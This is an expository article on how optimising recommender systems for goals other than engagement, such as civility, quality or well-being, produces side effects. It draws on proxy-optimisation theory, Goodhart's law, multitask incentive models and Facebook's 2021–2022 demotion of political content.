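# Side effects of optimising recommender systems for goals other than engagement

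## How a recommender is given a goal, and what counts as a side effect

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as posts, videos, songs, news stories or products. Most large recommenders order items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Over the past decade or so, platforms and researchers have tried to optimise recommenders for other goals, such as user satisfaction, civility, accurate news, less political hostility, diversity and fair treatment of creators. Each such change also affects outcomes that nobody intended to change. For example, a platform that demotes sensational videos may lose viewing time for a few weeks, and some publishers may lose much of their audience.

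The earliest recommenders used people's ratings rather than engagement. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for the discussion forum Usenet, asked people to rate each post with a single keystroke and predicted a user's ratings from those of similar users. Netflix began with star ratings. Designers found it hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so they turned to clicks and purchases instead, according to *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit partnership of companies, universities and civil society groups. Engagement became a proxy for how much a person values an item, which nobody could measure directly.

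### From a pool of items to a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a broad design that commercial recommenders now share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then narrows possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user at that moment. Machine-learning models score each of these candidates, and the system sorts them by score. Many systems then compare the top items with one another so that a single topic or source does not fill the feed.

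X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in much detail. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced what happens when a user opens the For You feed. The software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest found using models of the user's interests. It predicts how the user would react to each post, drops those that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

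X released a newer version of the code on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported. In documentation updated that May, X (2026) lists fifteen reactions that its model predicts for every post, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, muting, blocking and reporting. The model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, and a later step lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly. Facebook's feed works in a similar way, but Meta counts over 100 prediction models, which draw on thousands of signals about the post, the person who shared it and the person reading.

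### The value model

Something has to turn all these predictions into one number per item. That is the job of the value model:

score = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₙ·pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will have a particular reaction to this item, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that reaction. Blocking an author or reporting a post carries a negative weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

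The weights X published in 2023 were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the reply weight to 5.0. An invented example with two posts shows what such a cut can do. The first post has a predicted 20% chance of a like, 2% chance of a repost and 1% chance of a reply. For the second, the chances are 4%, 1% and 2%. Under the 2023 weights, the first post scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.255 and the second scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.30, so the second ranks higher. If only the reply weight changes to 5.0, the scores become 0.17 and 0.13, and the first post ranks higher even though the posts and their predictions are the same.

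Production formulas are messier than this. They often have hundreds of extra terms and adjustments for context, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's live system depends on models, lists or settings missing from its published code. For instance, the code multiplies the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, but X can override that default in production. Outsiders therefore know the form of the value model much better than its current numbers.

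A designer who wants the feed to serve something besides engagement can intervene at several points. The most direct option is to add a new prediction to the ranking score. Facebook asks some users whether a post was "worth your time", uses the answers to predict what other people would find worthwhile, and combines those predictions with the predicted clicks and comments. A designer can also change the weight on an existing prediction, which needs no new model. In 2021 Facebook stopped raising the scores of political posts for predicted comments and shares. Designers can also filter items out altogether, or raise or lower the score of a whole class of items, as YouTube does with videos that its classifier labels as sensational.

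The designer can also change the data the models learn from, which alters the forecasts without changing the weights. This can happen by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how even a temporary change to a feed produces new user responses, which the recommender learns from at its next update.

A goal can also shape a recommender without appearing in the formula. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, point out that a company can track how common clickbait is on its platform and prefer to launch those changes that reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a platform may be said to maximise something:

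- targets for the whole company or a team, such as daily active users
- team goals over 6 to 12 months, which analysts measure against a holdout group (users who stay on the old system)
- the results that decide whether a feature launches, usually after a test of one or two weeks
- the terms of the value model itself

The claim that a platform "optimises for well-being" is almost uninformative without knowing the level at which the goal is applied. A goal used only to decide which small changes to launch affects the recommender slowly, and it has no weight that an outsider could find.

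### Why platforms rank by engagement, and what else they have tried

Platforms rank by engagement because it brings people back. Several companies at the workshop reported long-running experiments that kept some users on a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and had lower retention, meaning that they were less likely to keep coming back, and the gap persisted for months or years. Public figures point the same way:

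| Experiment with a chronological or nearly chronological feed | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after ten days, and still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, group running since 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These figures measure time and views. The stronger claim about retention rests largely on what company staff said at the workshop. The comparison is also imperfect, because the ranked feeds were ranked using many factors besides engagement and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters. Still, the effects are large and consistent across companies, and the commercial reason to optimise for engagement does not depend on advertising. Partnership on AI notes that engagement dominates recommendation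 even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC.

Engagement is a rough proxy. Clickbait is the clearest example, because a misleading headline gets the click and then disappoints the reader. Many workshop participants had found that content with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality, especially political and health content. A 2019 internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be rated low quality on the company's own scale. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) argues more broadly that engagement ranking is far from value-neutral and favours short-term, individual values such as enjoyment and novelty.

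Critics also blame engagement ranking for addiction, depression and political polarisation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that polarisation in the United States began to rise decades before social media existed. In one experiment, paying Americans to stay off social media for several weeks slightly reduced their polarisation over issues, but in a similar experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, a measure of ethnic hostility went up. Some alternative goals therefore address a problem that platforms had documented in their own data, while others address one that researchers still dispute.

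Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, dates YouTube's use of satisfaction measures to around 2015 and Facebook's use of well-being measures to 2017. In most cases the new goal joined engagement in the ranking and did not replace it. The main alternatives, with a case of each in use, are these:

| Goal | Example in use | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | YouTube predicts how each user would answer a survey about a video | Cunningham and colleagues |
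| Well-being | Facebook's 2018 turn towards "meaningful social interactions" | Stray, Vendrov and colleagues |
| Quality | YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Accuracy | Facebook uses fact-checkers' ratings among its signals for demoting posts | Meta |
| Civility | The New York Times used a toxicity model to sort reader comments before human review | Stray, Vendrov and colleagues |
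| Bridging content (content that opposing sides both value) | Twitter's Community Notes favours notes that draw support across the usual divide | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Diversity | A Dutch news publisher raised the share of its articles that its system recommended to anyone | Stray, Vendrov and colleagues |
| Fairness to creators | Spotify treats a playlist as fair if it mixes artists at different levels of popularity | Stray, Vendrov and colleagues |

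The entries for civility and bridging are the thinnest because neither covers the ranking of a main feed. The civility entry concerns a queue for moderators, and the bridging entry concerns notes attached to posts. Letting users choose the values that rank their feed is still experimental. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* reports an experiment that gave people such controls. The average rank correlation between the 188 resulting feeds and the engagement order was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

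### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change that pursuing the chosen goal causes in an outcome outside that goal. The change is relative to what would have happened under the old ranking, and it need not be bad. For example, making a feed more diverse often raises engagement, which is unlikely to bother a platform that wanted only the diversity.

A loss that the platform accepted in advance is not a side effect. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. If managers had considered such a loss beforehand and gone ahead, it was not a side effect. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group, and that gain was a welcome side effect unless somebody had planned on it. Product teams often decide in advance how far other metrics may fall. They did not agree to a drop beyond that limit, so it makes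 sense to count the excess as a side effect.

Failing to reach the goal is different from causing a side effect. Stray, Halevy and colleagues discuss a news service that shows readers more political variety in the hope of making them more tolerant. The plan assumes that readers currently see too little variety and that seeing more will help. It fails if readers react against the unfamiliar views and become less tolerant. If tolerance rises but the extra articles are of poorer quality, the loss of quality is a side effect.

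A harm that the old ranking already caused, such as clickbait, is not a side effect of a change if it merely continues afterwards. But the old ranking may also have been limiting other harms. When researchers moved users to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the previous feeds included quality terms as well as engagement predictions. A platform that made the same switch to give users a simpler feed would have to count that rise as a side effect.

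Whether an outcome counts as a side effect depends on exactly what the goal was, as YouTube's 2012 change to its ranking shows. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that ranking videos by clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles. YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time, after which clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long run. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. If that happened at YouTube, the compulsive viewing was a side effect if the goal was to reduce misleading clicks, but much of it was a failure to meet the goal if the aim was to satisfy viewers, because watch time was a poor proxy for satisfaction. Researchers have not settled whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that people find absorbing and later regret, so the size of the effect is unknown whichever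 goal is assumed.

The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* is easier to classify. It temporarily added reminder videos to users' feeds. The recommender learned about users' tastes from their responses, and this changed the rest of the feed too. Nobody had set out to retrain the recommender, so the lasting change counts as a side effect even where users liked the new feed better.

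Some side effects fall on people other than the viewer, and viewers themselves may be affected unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users; a feed with many diet videos is harmless to most people but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Other users are affected when a viewer comments on or shares fewer of their posts. Creators and publishers gain or lose exposure, which is sometimes their reason to stay on the platform. The chronological-feed experiments measured only viewers, so they don't show the effects on the other two groups.

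Recommender systems can also affect people who never use the service. Driving directions can send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, and product recommendations can encourage purchases that damage the environment. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to society at large, including risks to civic discourse, elections, public health and minors. The design of their recommender systems is one of the factors they must examine.

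## Why pursuing one goal changes others

A new ranking goal affects other outcomes for three main reasons. A feed has a limited number of places, so every post that moves up pushes another one down. The traits of posts are correlated, so selecting for one trait also changes how much of the others people see. And optimising strongly for a score tends to favour items that do well on what it measures but badly on what it omits, whether the score measures clicks, civility or well-being.

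### A feed with ten places

An invented feed with ten places shows how this works. The pool of candidates contains ten posts of each of four types, which score as follows:

| Type of post | Engagement | Civility | Accuracy | Engagement + civility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable political reporting | 6 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Partisan attack | 9 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Family photo | 5 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Cheerful health myth | 7 | 8 | 1 | 15 |

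Ranking by engagement fills the feed with partisan attacks, so average civility is 1 and average accuracy is 3. Suppose the platform finds this too hostile and ranks by engagement plus civility. Health myths now take all ten places. Civility rises from 1 to 8, as the platform hoped, but accuracy falls from 3 to 1. The myths rank highest because they are almost as engaging as the attacks and far more polite, and the formula doesn't include accuracy. A minimum accuracy score would have kept them out.

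The size of the side effect is a matter of arithmetic:

change in average accuracy = share of places that change hands × (average accuracy of the new posts − average accuracy of the posts they replace)

In this example, the result is 1 × (1 − 3) = −2. The same calculation works for any other trait, and it means that nobody can predict a side effect from the demoted posts alone. When Facebook stopped boosting political posts for predicted comments in 2021, the effect on accuracy depended as much on which posts moved up as on which moved down.

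Civility and accuracy are almost unrelated across the forty posts in this pool, with a correlation of about −0.2. Accuracy still suffers because the type of post that best combines engagement and civility, and so ranks at the very top, happens to be the least accurate. An analyst who checked only the correlation beforehand might have missed this.

The new goal can leave accuracy unchanged, lower it or raise it, depending on its weight. If a point of civility counts for less than about 0.29 points of engagement, attacks still fill the feed. If it counts for more than 2, family photos fill the feed and accuracy rises to 5. Reliable reporting doesn't appear at any weight, because the myths score higher on both engagement and civility. In a real feed the changes would be more gradual, since posts of the same type vary.

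### When the objective covers only part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this problem. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives an optimiser a proxy for this utility that covers only some of the attributes. The optimiser then increases the proxy step by step until no further increase is possible.

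If the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it further and use the freed resources to improve one that the objective includes. The lowest possible value may still be tolerable.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is disastrous. Suppose that, for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then optimising any incomplete proxy, by any method, eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, without compactness, the optimiser can push some incomplete proxy to its limit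 while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Diminishing returns are a typical reason the compactness condition holds. If each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses than the last, a trade that was worthwhile at first eventually stops being worthwhile. The proof that diminishing returns are sufficient also requires total utility and total resource use to each be a sum of separate contributions from each attribute.

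Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises this proxy, starting from a chronological or random feed, the designer's utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. Whichever two attributes the proxy covers, utility eventually falls below its starting level.

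The best possible allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement quality gives each about 7.1 and gives diversity and well-being nothing, for a total of about 14. This loss is moderate, whereas the unlimited losses in the theorem can occur only if an omitted attribute can become extremely bad.

The ten-place feed is similar. If engagement, civility and accuracy matter equally, the average post in the feed is worth 13 under engagement ranking and 16 after the platform adds civility to the ranking. So the change is an improvement overall, despite its side effect. But a random selection from the pool would average 16.75, better than either.

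Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work. The simplest is to hold every attribute that the proxy omits at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Product teams try something similar when they limit how far other metrics may fall, but only for outcomes they measure. It is hard to avoid changing the many things that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to let the person revise the proxy as the optimiser works. This guarantees nothing in the worst case, where the optimiser might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react, and the only safe course would be to switch it off immediately. If the optimiser never wastes resources in this way, the person can build the proxy from the attributes that currently offer the most utility for the resources they use, and small improvements in that proxy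 are sure to help. Repeating this keeps utility rising as long as the world changes slowly compared with the revisions.

Combining the two works best. At each step, the optimiser trades off only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value and holds the rest fixed. Under some standard assumptions about the shape of benefits and costs, this leads to the best possible state.

The speed condition is hard to meet for a goal such as well-being. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out that well-being changes slowly while algorithms optimise quickly. A platform may revise its ranking several times before the first revision's effect on people's lives becomes visible.

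### Where real feeds differ from the model

Some of the differences make the theorem too pessimistic about feeds. In the model, the optimiser can exchange any attribute for any other in small amounts, but a ranker can only choose between whole posts with fixed attributes, so an attribute left out of its objective need not end up at its minimum. Ranking the ten-place feed by engagement leaves accuracy at 3, although the pool contains posts that score 1. A feed also can't be less accurate than the least accurate posts available, and moderation removes some of those. The harm to readers or society may not have such a clear limit.

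The pool of posts available to rank also depends on the metric, because creators make different things when the ranking changes. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) emphasises this in its comparison of ranking rules. A new goal could attract better posts than the model allows for, or posts that exploit the goal's weaknesses.

Other differences make the theorem too optimistic. It covers only attributes missing from the proxy, but those in the proxy can suffer too. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an agent that manages a restaurant, and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. Under some ways of weighing the two, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The ten-place feed likewise sacrifices civility completely when civility has a small positive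 weight.

*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) studies a mathematical model in which recommendations influence users' opinions. The recommender's objective includes terms for both engagement and polarisation. If the weight on engagement is too large relative to the other terms, the optimal policy may fail to keep opinions within any bounds.

The theorem also assumes one person with one set of values. On a platform, viewers, creators and advertisers want different things, and the same change can help one group and harm another. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) separates these interests in a small simulation. Users in a network repeatedly play a game in which they can cooperate or cheat, and a recommender suggests new contacts. Users look for a new contact only when an existing one cheats, so the recommender generates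 the most activity by suggesting contacts who cheat.

Recommenders trained to maximise that activity usually led to worse outcomes than those trained to increase cooperation. Carvalho also tried a "fair" rule that matched cooperators with cooperators and cheats with cheats. It produced less cooperation than random suggestions did, perhaps because it cut cheats off from cooperators they might have imitated, but Carvalho did not test that explanation. The simulation is far too simple to predict what a real platform would do, but it shows how a recommender can gain activity by making users dissatisfied, and how a rule that sounds fair can unexpectedly reduce cooperation.

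### Rewarding one task among several

Economists have studied a similar problem in how employees are paid. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the tests covered. Similarly, factory workers paid per piece may sacrifice quality for quantity or take poor care of the machines.

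In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus for the measured task has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost to the worker of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller. It can be zero or negative even when the measurement is perfect. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger.

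In some cases the best contract has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a building contractor whose work would be worthless if done without care, but whose care the customer can't measure. A bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's effort away from that care, so a fixed fee is better. The fixed fee works because people will do some work, and do it properly, without a bonus.

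The comparison with recommenders is imperfect because a ranker has no professional pride to guide it in the absence of a bonus, and it has to order posts by something. A chronological feed is perhaps the nearest equivalent to a fixed fee, but it has side effects of its own, such as more views for untrustworthy sources. The reasoning about bonuses still applies to ranking weights. Engagement should get a lower weight where engaging posts displace good posts whose quality the platform can't measure, and a higher weight where engagement and quality go together. The argument applies more directly to creators, who divide their effort between tasks and for whom a ranking weight works much like a piece rate.

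Holmstrom and Milgrom add that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one, and that restrictions are most useful when performance is hard to measure. A platform does much the same when it filters out unsafe posts before ranking.

### Goodhart's law

Even a goal that covers everything has to be measured. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

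Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. Choosing the items with the highest scores also means choosing those whose scores are too high by mistake. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height is related to ability, but the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional as players than they are in height. Every imperfect measure has this effect. On its own, it leads to disappointment more than harm, because the chosen items are still usually better than average.

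Extremal Goodhart occurs when high scores lie outside the range in which the measure was reliable. Time spent on a video may be a fair sign of interest at ordinary levels but not at very high ones. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives two reasons why the most engaging content may not be the most useful. Such content may keep people hooked, or it may take longer to give them what they came for, such as a long series of instructional videos when one short video would be enough.

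Causal Goodhart occurs when a platform changes a measure without changing what it used to indicate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems that optimise predicted ratings, gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if people comment more on posts they find worthwhile, prompting them to comment on everything won't make the posts more worthwhile.

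Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the perhaps apocryphal story of a colonial reward for dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. In recommender systems, these people are the content suppliers. *CHASE* (2026) studies agents that keep rewriting content to rank higher under a fixed ranker, which changes the whole body of content being ranked.

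An error in the measure doesn't always cause a side effect. If a civility classifier makes random mistakes, the top-ranked posts will be less civil than their scores indicate, and the platform just falls short of its goal. But if the classifier tends to overrate the civility of cheerful falsehoods, the top-ranked posts will also be less accurate.

The harm from selecting strongly on a measure depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. If very large errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare (a heavy tail), the highest values of M may be mostly error. Past some point, selecting items with even higher M can then reduce G.

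For such errors, one suggested rough limit on how selective a system should be depends on the correlation between the measure and the goal. At a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top half of items can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. X chooses each feed from well over 1,000 candidate posts, so a user who reads only the first ten sees less than the top 1%.

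Normally distributed errors are much less dangerous, because extreme ones almost never occur. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation, a system could then choose roughly the top one in 50 billion, given a correlation of 0.99, before the measure lost its value. Whether a given correlation is reassuring or worthless therefore depends on errors too rare to affect it much.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results assume that the errors are unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. In what they call the benign case, the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the errors. The measure then gradually becomes uninformative among the top items, but the goal keeps rising. If instead the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones occur where the goal is lowest, selecting on the measure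 drives the goal to its minimum.

A clickbait video that gets a huge score because it misleads people would be an error of this second kind. Whether such errors dominate the top of real feeds is an empirical question. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

### When side effects are small or welcome

A side effect is beneficial when the posts that enter the feed are better on the omitted trait than the posts they replace. If the pool in the ten-place example contained no health myths, ranking by engagement plus civility would fill the feed with family photos, raising civility from 1 to 9 and accuracy from 3 to 5. A positive correlation between the chosen goal and the omitted trait makes a beneficial side effect more likely, but only if it holds near the top of the ranking, where places in the feed are decided.

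Side effects also tend to be smaller when the platform optimises weakly. If it applies the new formula to only two of the ten places, health myths replace two attacks. Average civility rises from 1 to 2.4 and accuracy falls from 3 to 2.6. The benefit shrinks along with the harm, so optimising weakly doesn't improve the trade-off here. It does improve the trade-off when returns diminish, because the first steps then bring the most benefit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a proxy based on very little information about the true goal can improve on the present situation if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough.

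Even a small change to the ranking can have large effects. The reminder videos in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* altered the ranking of only about 0.25% of the videos recommended each day to the users who received them. They still affected later engagement substantially, because the recommender learned from users' responses.

The last condition is slack, which means that the platform can serve one goal better without sacrificing much of another. *On the Perils of Optimizing the Measurable*, by Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, describes a model with slack, in which most users prefer popular items and a small minority strongly prefer niche ones. When that minority is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement recommends only popular items. A policy that starts with a mixture of popular and niche items and learns what each user likes gives users considerably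 more value and loses very little engagement. This result depends on the system recommending more than one item at a time, so that a niche item doesn't have to displace a popular one.

A longer feed can even reverse a side effect. With twenty places instead of ten, ranking by engagement would show the attacks and the health myths, with an average accuracy of 2. Adding civility to the formula would replace the attacks with the family photos and raise average accuracy to 3. With forty places, both formulas would show every post, and only the order would differ.

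## Removing or demoting content: what takes its place

When a platform removes or demotes posts, the rest of its ranking formula determines what takes their place. This replacement is called displacement. The best-documented case is Facebook's demotion of political posts from 2021, and the two main accounts of it differ on what happened to the quality of the news.

### What fills the empty places

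To demote content, a platform uses a rule or classifier to identify certain posts, such as those about politics. The ranker multiplies their scores by a number below one, or stops counting a prediction that used to raise them, and then sorts all the candidates again. Posts ranked below the demoted ones move up, and users see some that were previously too far down to reach. These replacements are the posts that score highest on the unchanged part of the formula. If that part mainly predicts engagement, an engaging political post is replaced by the next most engaging post about something else, whatever its quality.

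The replacements depend on each user's pool of candidate posts. When political posts are demoted, somebody who follows twenty football clubs will see more football, but somebody who follows little besides political pages has hardly anything to fill the gaps and may keep seeing the demoted posts. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) could demote posts from sources that shared a user's politics only as far as was possible without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. Users can also respond by reading less, so that some of the missing posts are not replaced.

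A demotion can also affect sources unequally even if it isn't based on source. In a hypothetical example, a user would normally see ten posts from a national newspaper and ten from a site that few people trust. Nine of the newspaper's posts are about politics or health, but only five of the site's are, because it also runs gossip and crime stories. If the platform demotes all posts about politics and health so far that the user doesn't see them, the newspaper has one post left and the site has five. The site has lost half its views, but its share of the news this user sees has risen from 50% to 83%. Whether an analyst reports a fall or a rise in untrustworthy news therefore depends on whether they count views or calculate shares.

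Classifier errors can also affect what takes the place of demoted content. A classifier trained on mainstream political reporting may miss a conspiracy theory that names no politician. The theory then keeps its score and moves up the ranking as the political content around it is demoted.

### Facebook's demotion of political posts

On 27 January 2021, three weeks after the riot at the US Capitol, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook's users didn't want "politics and fighting" to take over their experience, as Social Media Today recounts. Two weeks later, in *Political Content in Feeds*, an announcement that Facebook kept updating until 2025, Stepanov and Gupta described temporary tests of ways to show users less political content. The tests covered a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and soon afterwards in the United States. They exempted posts from government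 agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities.

By August 2021, Facebook was expanding tests that changed the value model for political posts, putting less weight on the predicted chance of a comment or share and more on the predicted chance of negative feedback. It warned that the changes would affect public affairs content more broadly and that publishers might lose traffic. Since Facebook had accepted some loss of news traffic in advance, the side effect to look for is a much bigger loss for trusted publishers than for others.

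In May 2022 Facebook reported that test participants said they saw less content they did not find valuable. By July it had applied the new weights worldwide. In April 2023 it announced that it was giving more weight to predictions based on user surveys and taking steps to avoid showing several political posts in a row.

In January 2023, Horwitz, Hagey and Glazer reported in *The Wall Street Journal*, based on internal documents, that Facebook had entirely stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise the scores of posts on civic topics, though it had announced only "less emphasis" on comments and shares. People used Facebook less as a result, and the company accepted the loss. Some of its researchers had argued for years for a milder version of the change, because it would make the platform less viral without censoring any viewpoint or relying on inaccurate classifiers. Election Law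 Blog reproduced the opening of the article, and Techdirt quoted later passages in *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out ...*.

In late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board chose a more drastic option and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible in the main feed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*, the company tested this in the United States and Canada, and Zuckerberg stopped it by the end of June 2022.

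The *Journal* reported three unintended consequences of this plan:

- Views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, fell more than views of outlets that users considered less trustworthy.
- User complaints about misinformation rose.
- Charitable donations through Facebook's fundraising product fell in the first half of 2022.

Techdirt suggests that trusted publishers lost more because established outlets do much of the reporting on sensitive topics. A rule about topics would then affect them most, even if nobody intended it. The extra complaints would fit this explanation if dubious posts made up more of the remaining news, but users may also complain more when a feed annoys them for other reasons.

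The fall in donations is harder to explain. Fundraisers spread when people share them, and some are for health or social causes that a classifier might label sensitive. But donations can also fall for reasons unrelated to ranking, and a six-month decline alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

Some retellings go further than the original. The Washington Examiner writes that engagement with outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60% while engagement with less trustworthy outlets rose. The *Journal* reported only that views of the better publishers fell more, so less trusted outlets could also have lost views and still ended up with a larger share.

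The demotion reduced political content. Facebook estimated that politics fell from 6% of views in the feed around the 2020 election to less than 3%, although some of that fall would probably have happened anyway after the election. The share of US users who thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics stayed at about 60%.

According to an internal presentation, most users wanted to see at least as much civic content as they already did, but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. This helps explain why they were not more grateful. Topic was a poor proxy for what bothered them, and demoting posts by topic removed much that they wanted. Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said the changes the company finally adopted reduced politics "while giving people the experiences they want" (The Washington Times, 2023).

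### Which news outlets lost more

In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied Facebook's changes from outside the company. They collected 5.2 million posts that 40 US news organisations published between January 2016 and February 2025, along with 7.9 billion reactions to them, such as likes. For comparison, they collected about 396,000 posts from 21 pages unrelated to news, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

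Using a statistical method, the researchers first identified eleven dates when the pattern of reactions changed. They then estimated how many reactions a typical post from a typical outlet received in each interval between those dates, so that a few giant publishers would not dominate the results.

By this estimate, reactions per news post fell 78%, from 2,397 in the months around the 2020 election to 520 between June 2023 and March 2024, while reactions to the non-news pages rose by the same percentage. The news outlets were posting about as often as before, visits to a subset of their websites stayed fairly stable, and news sharing didn't decline in parallel on other platforms. Talaga and colleagues conclude that Facebook's ranking changes were the likely cause.

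That conclusion is convincing, but the drop is as large as 78% partly because it is measured from an election peak. In the quieter two years before April 2020, a typical news post received 1,551 reactions. Measured from that level, the drop is about two-thirds.

Displacement also complicates the comparison with other pages. If Netflix and the NFL took some of the places that news lost, the demotion raised reactions to their pages, and those reactions no longer show what would have happened without it. Talaga and colleagues estimate that reactions to news ended up 88% below the level that the non-news trend implied, but part of that gap may come from gains by other pages rather than losses to news.

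Talaga and colleagues also found that low-quality outlets suffered most, which seems to contradict the *Journal*. They used expert ratings to divide the 40 outlets into three tiers of similar size. The estimated reactions per post were:

| Period | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to February 2021 | 4,896 | 1,485 | 1,896 |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 3,405 | 1,105 | 1,532 |
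| April to October 2022 | 1,749 | 908 | 1,047 |
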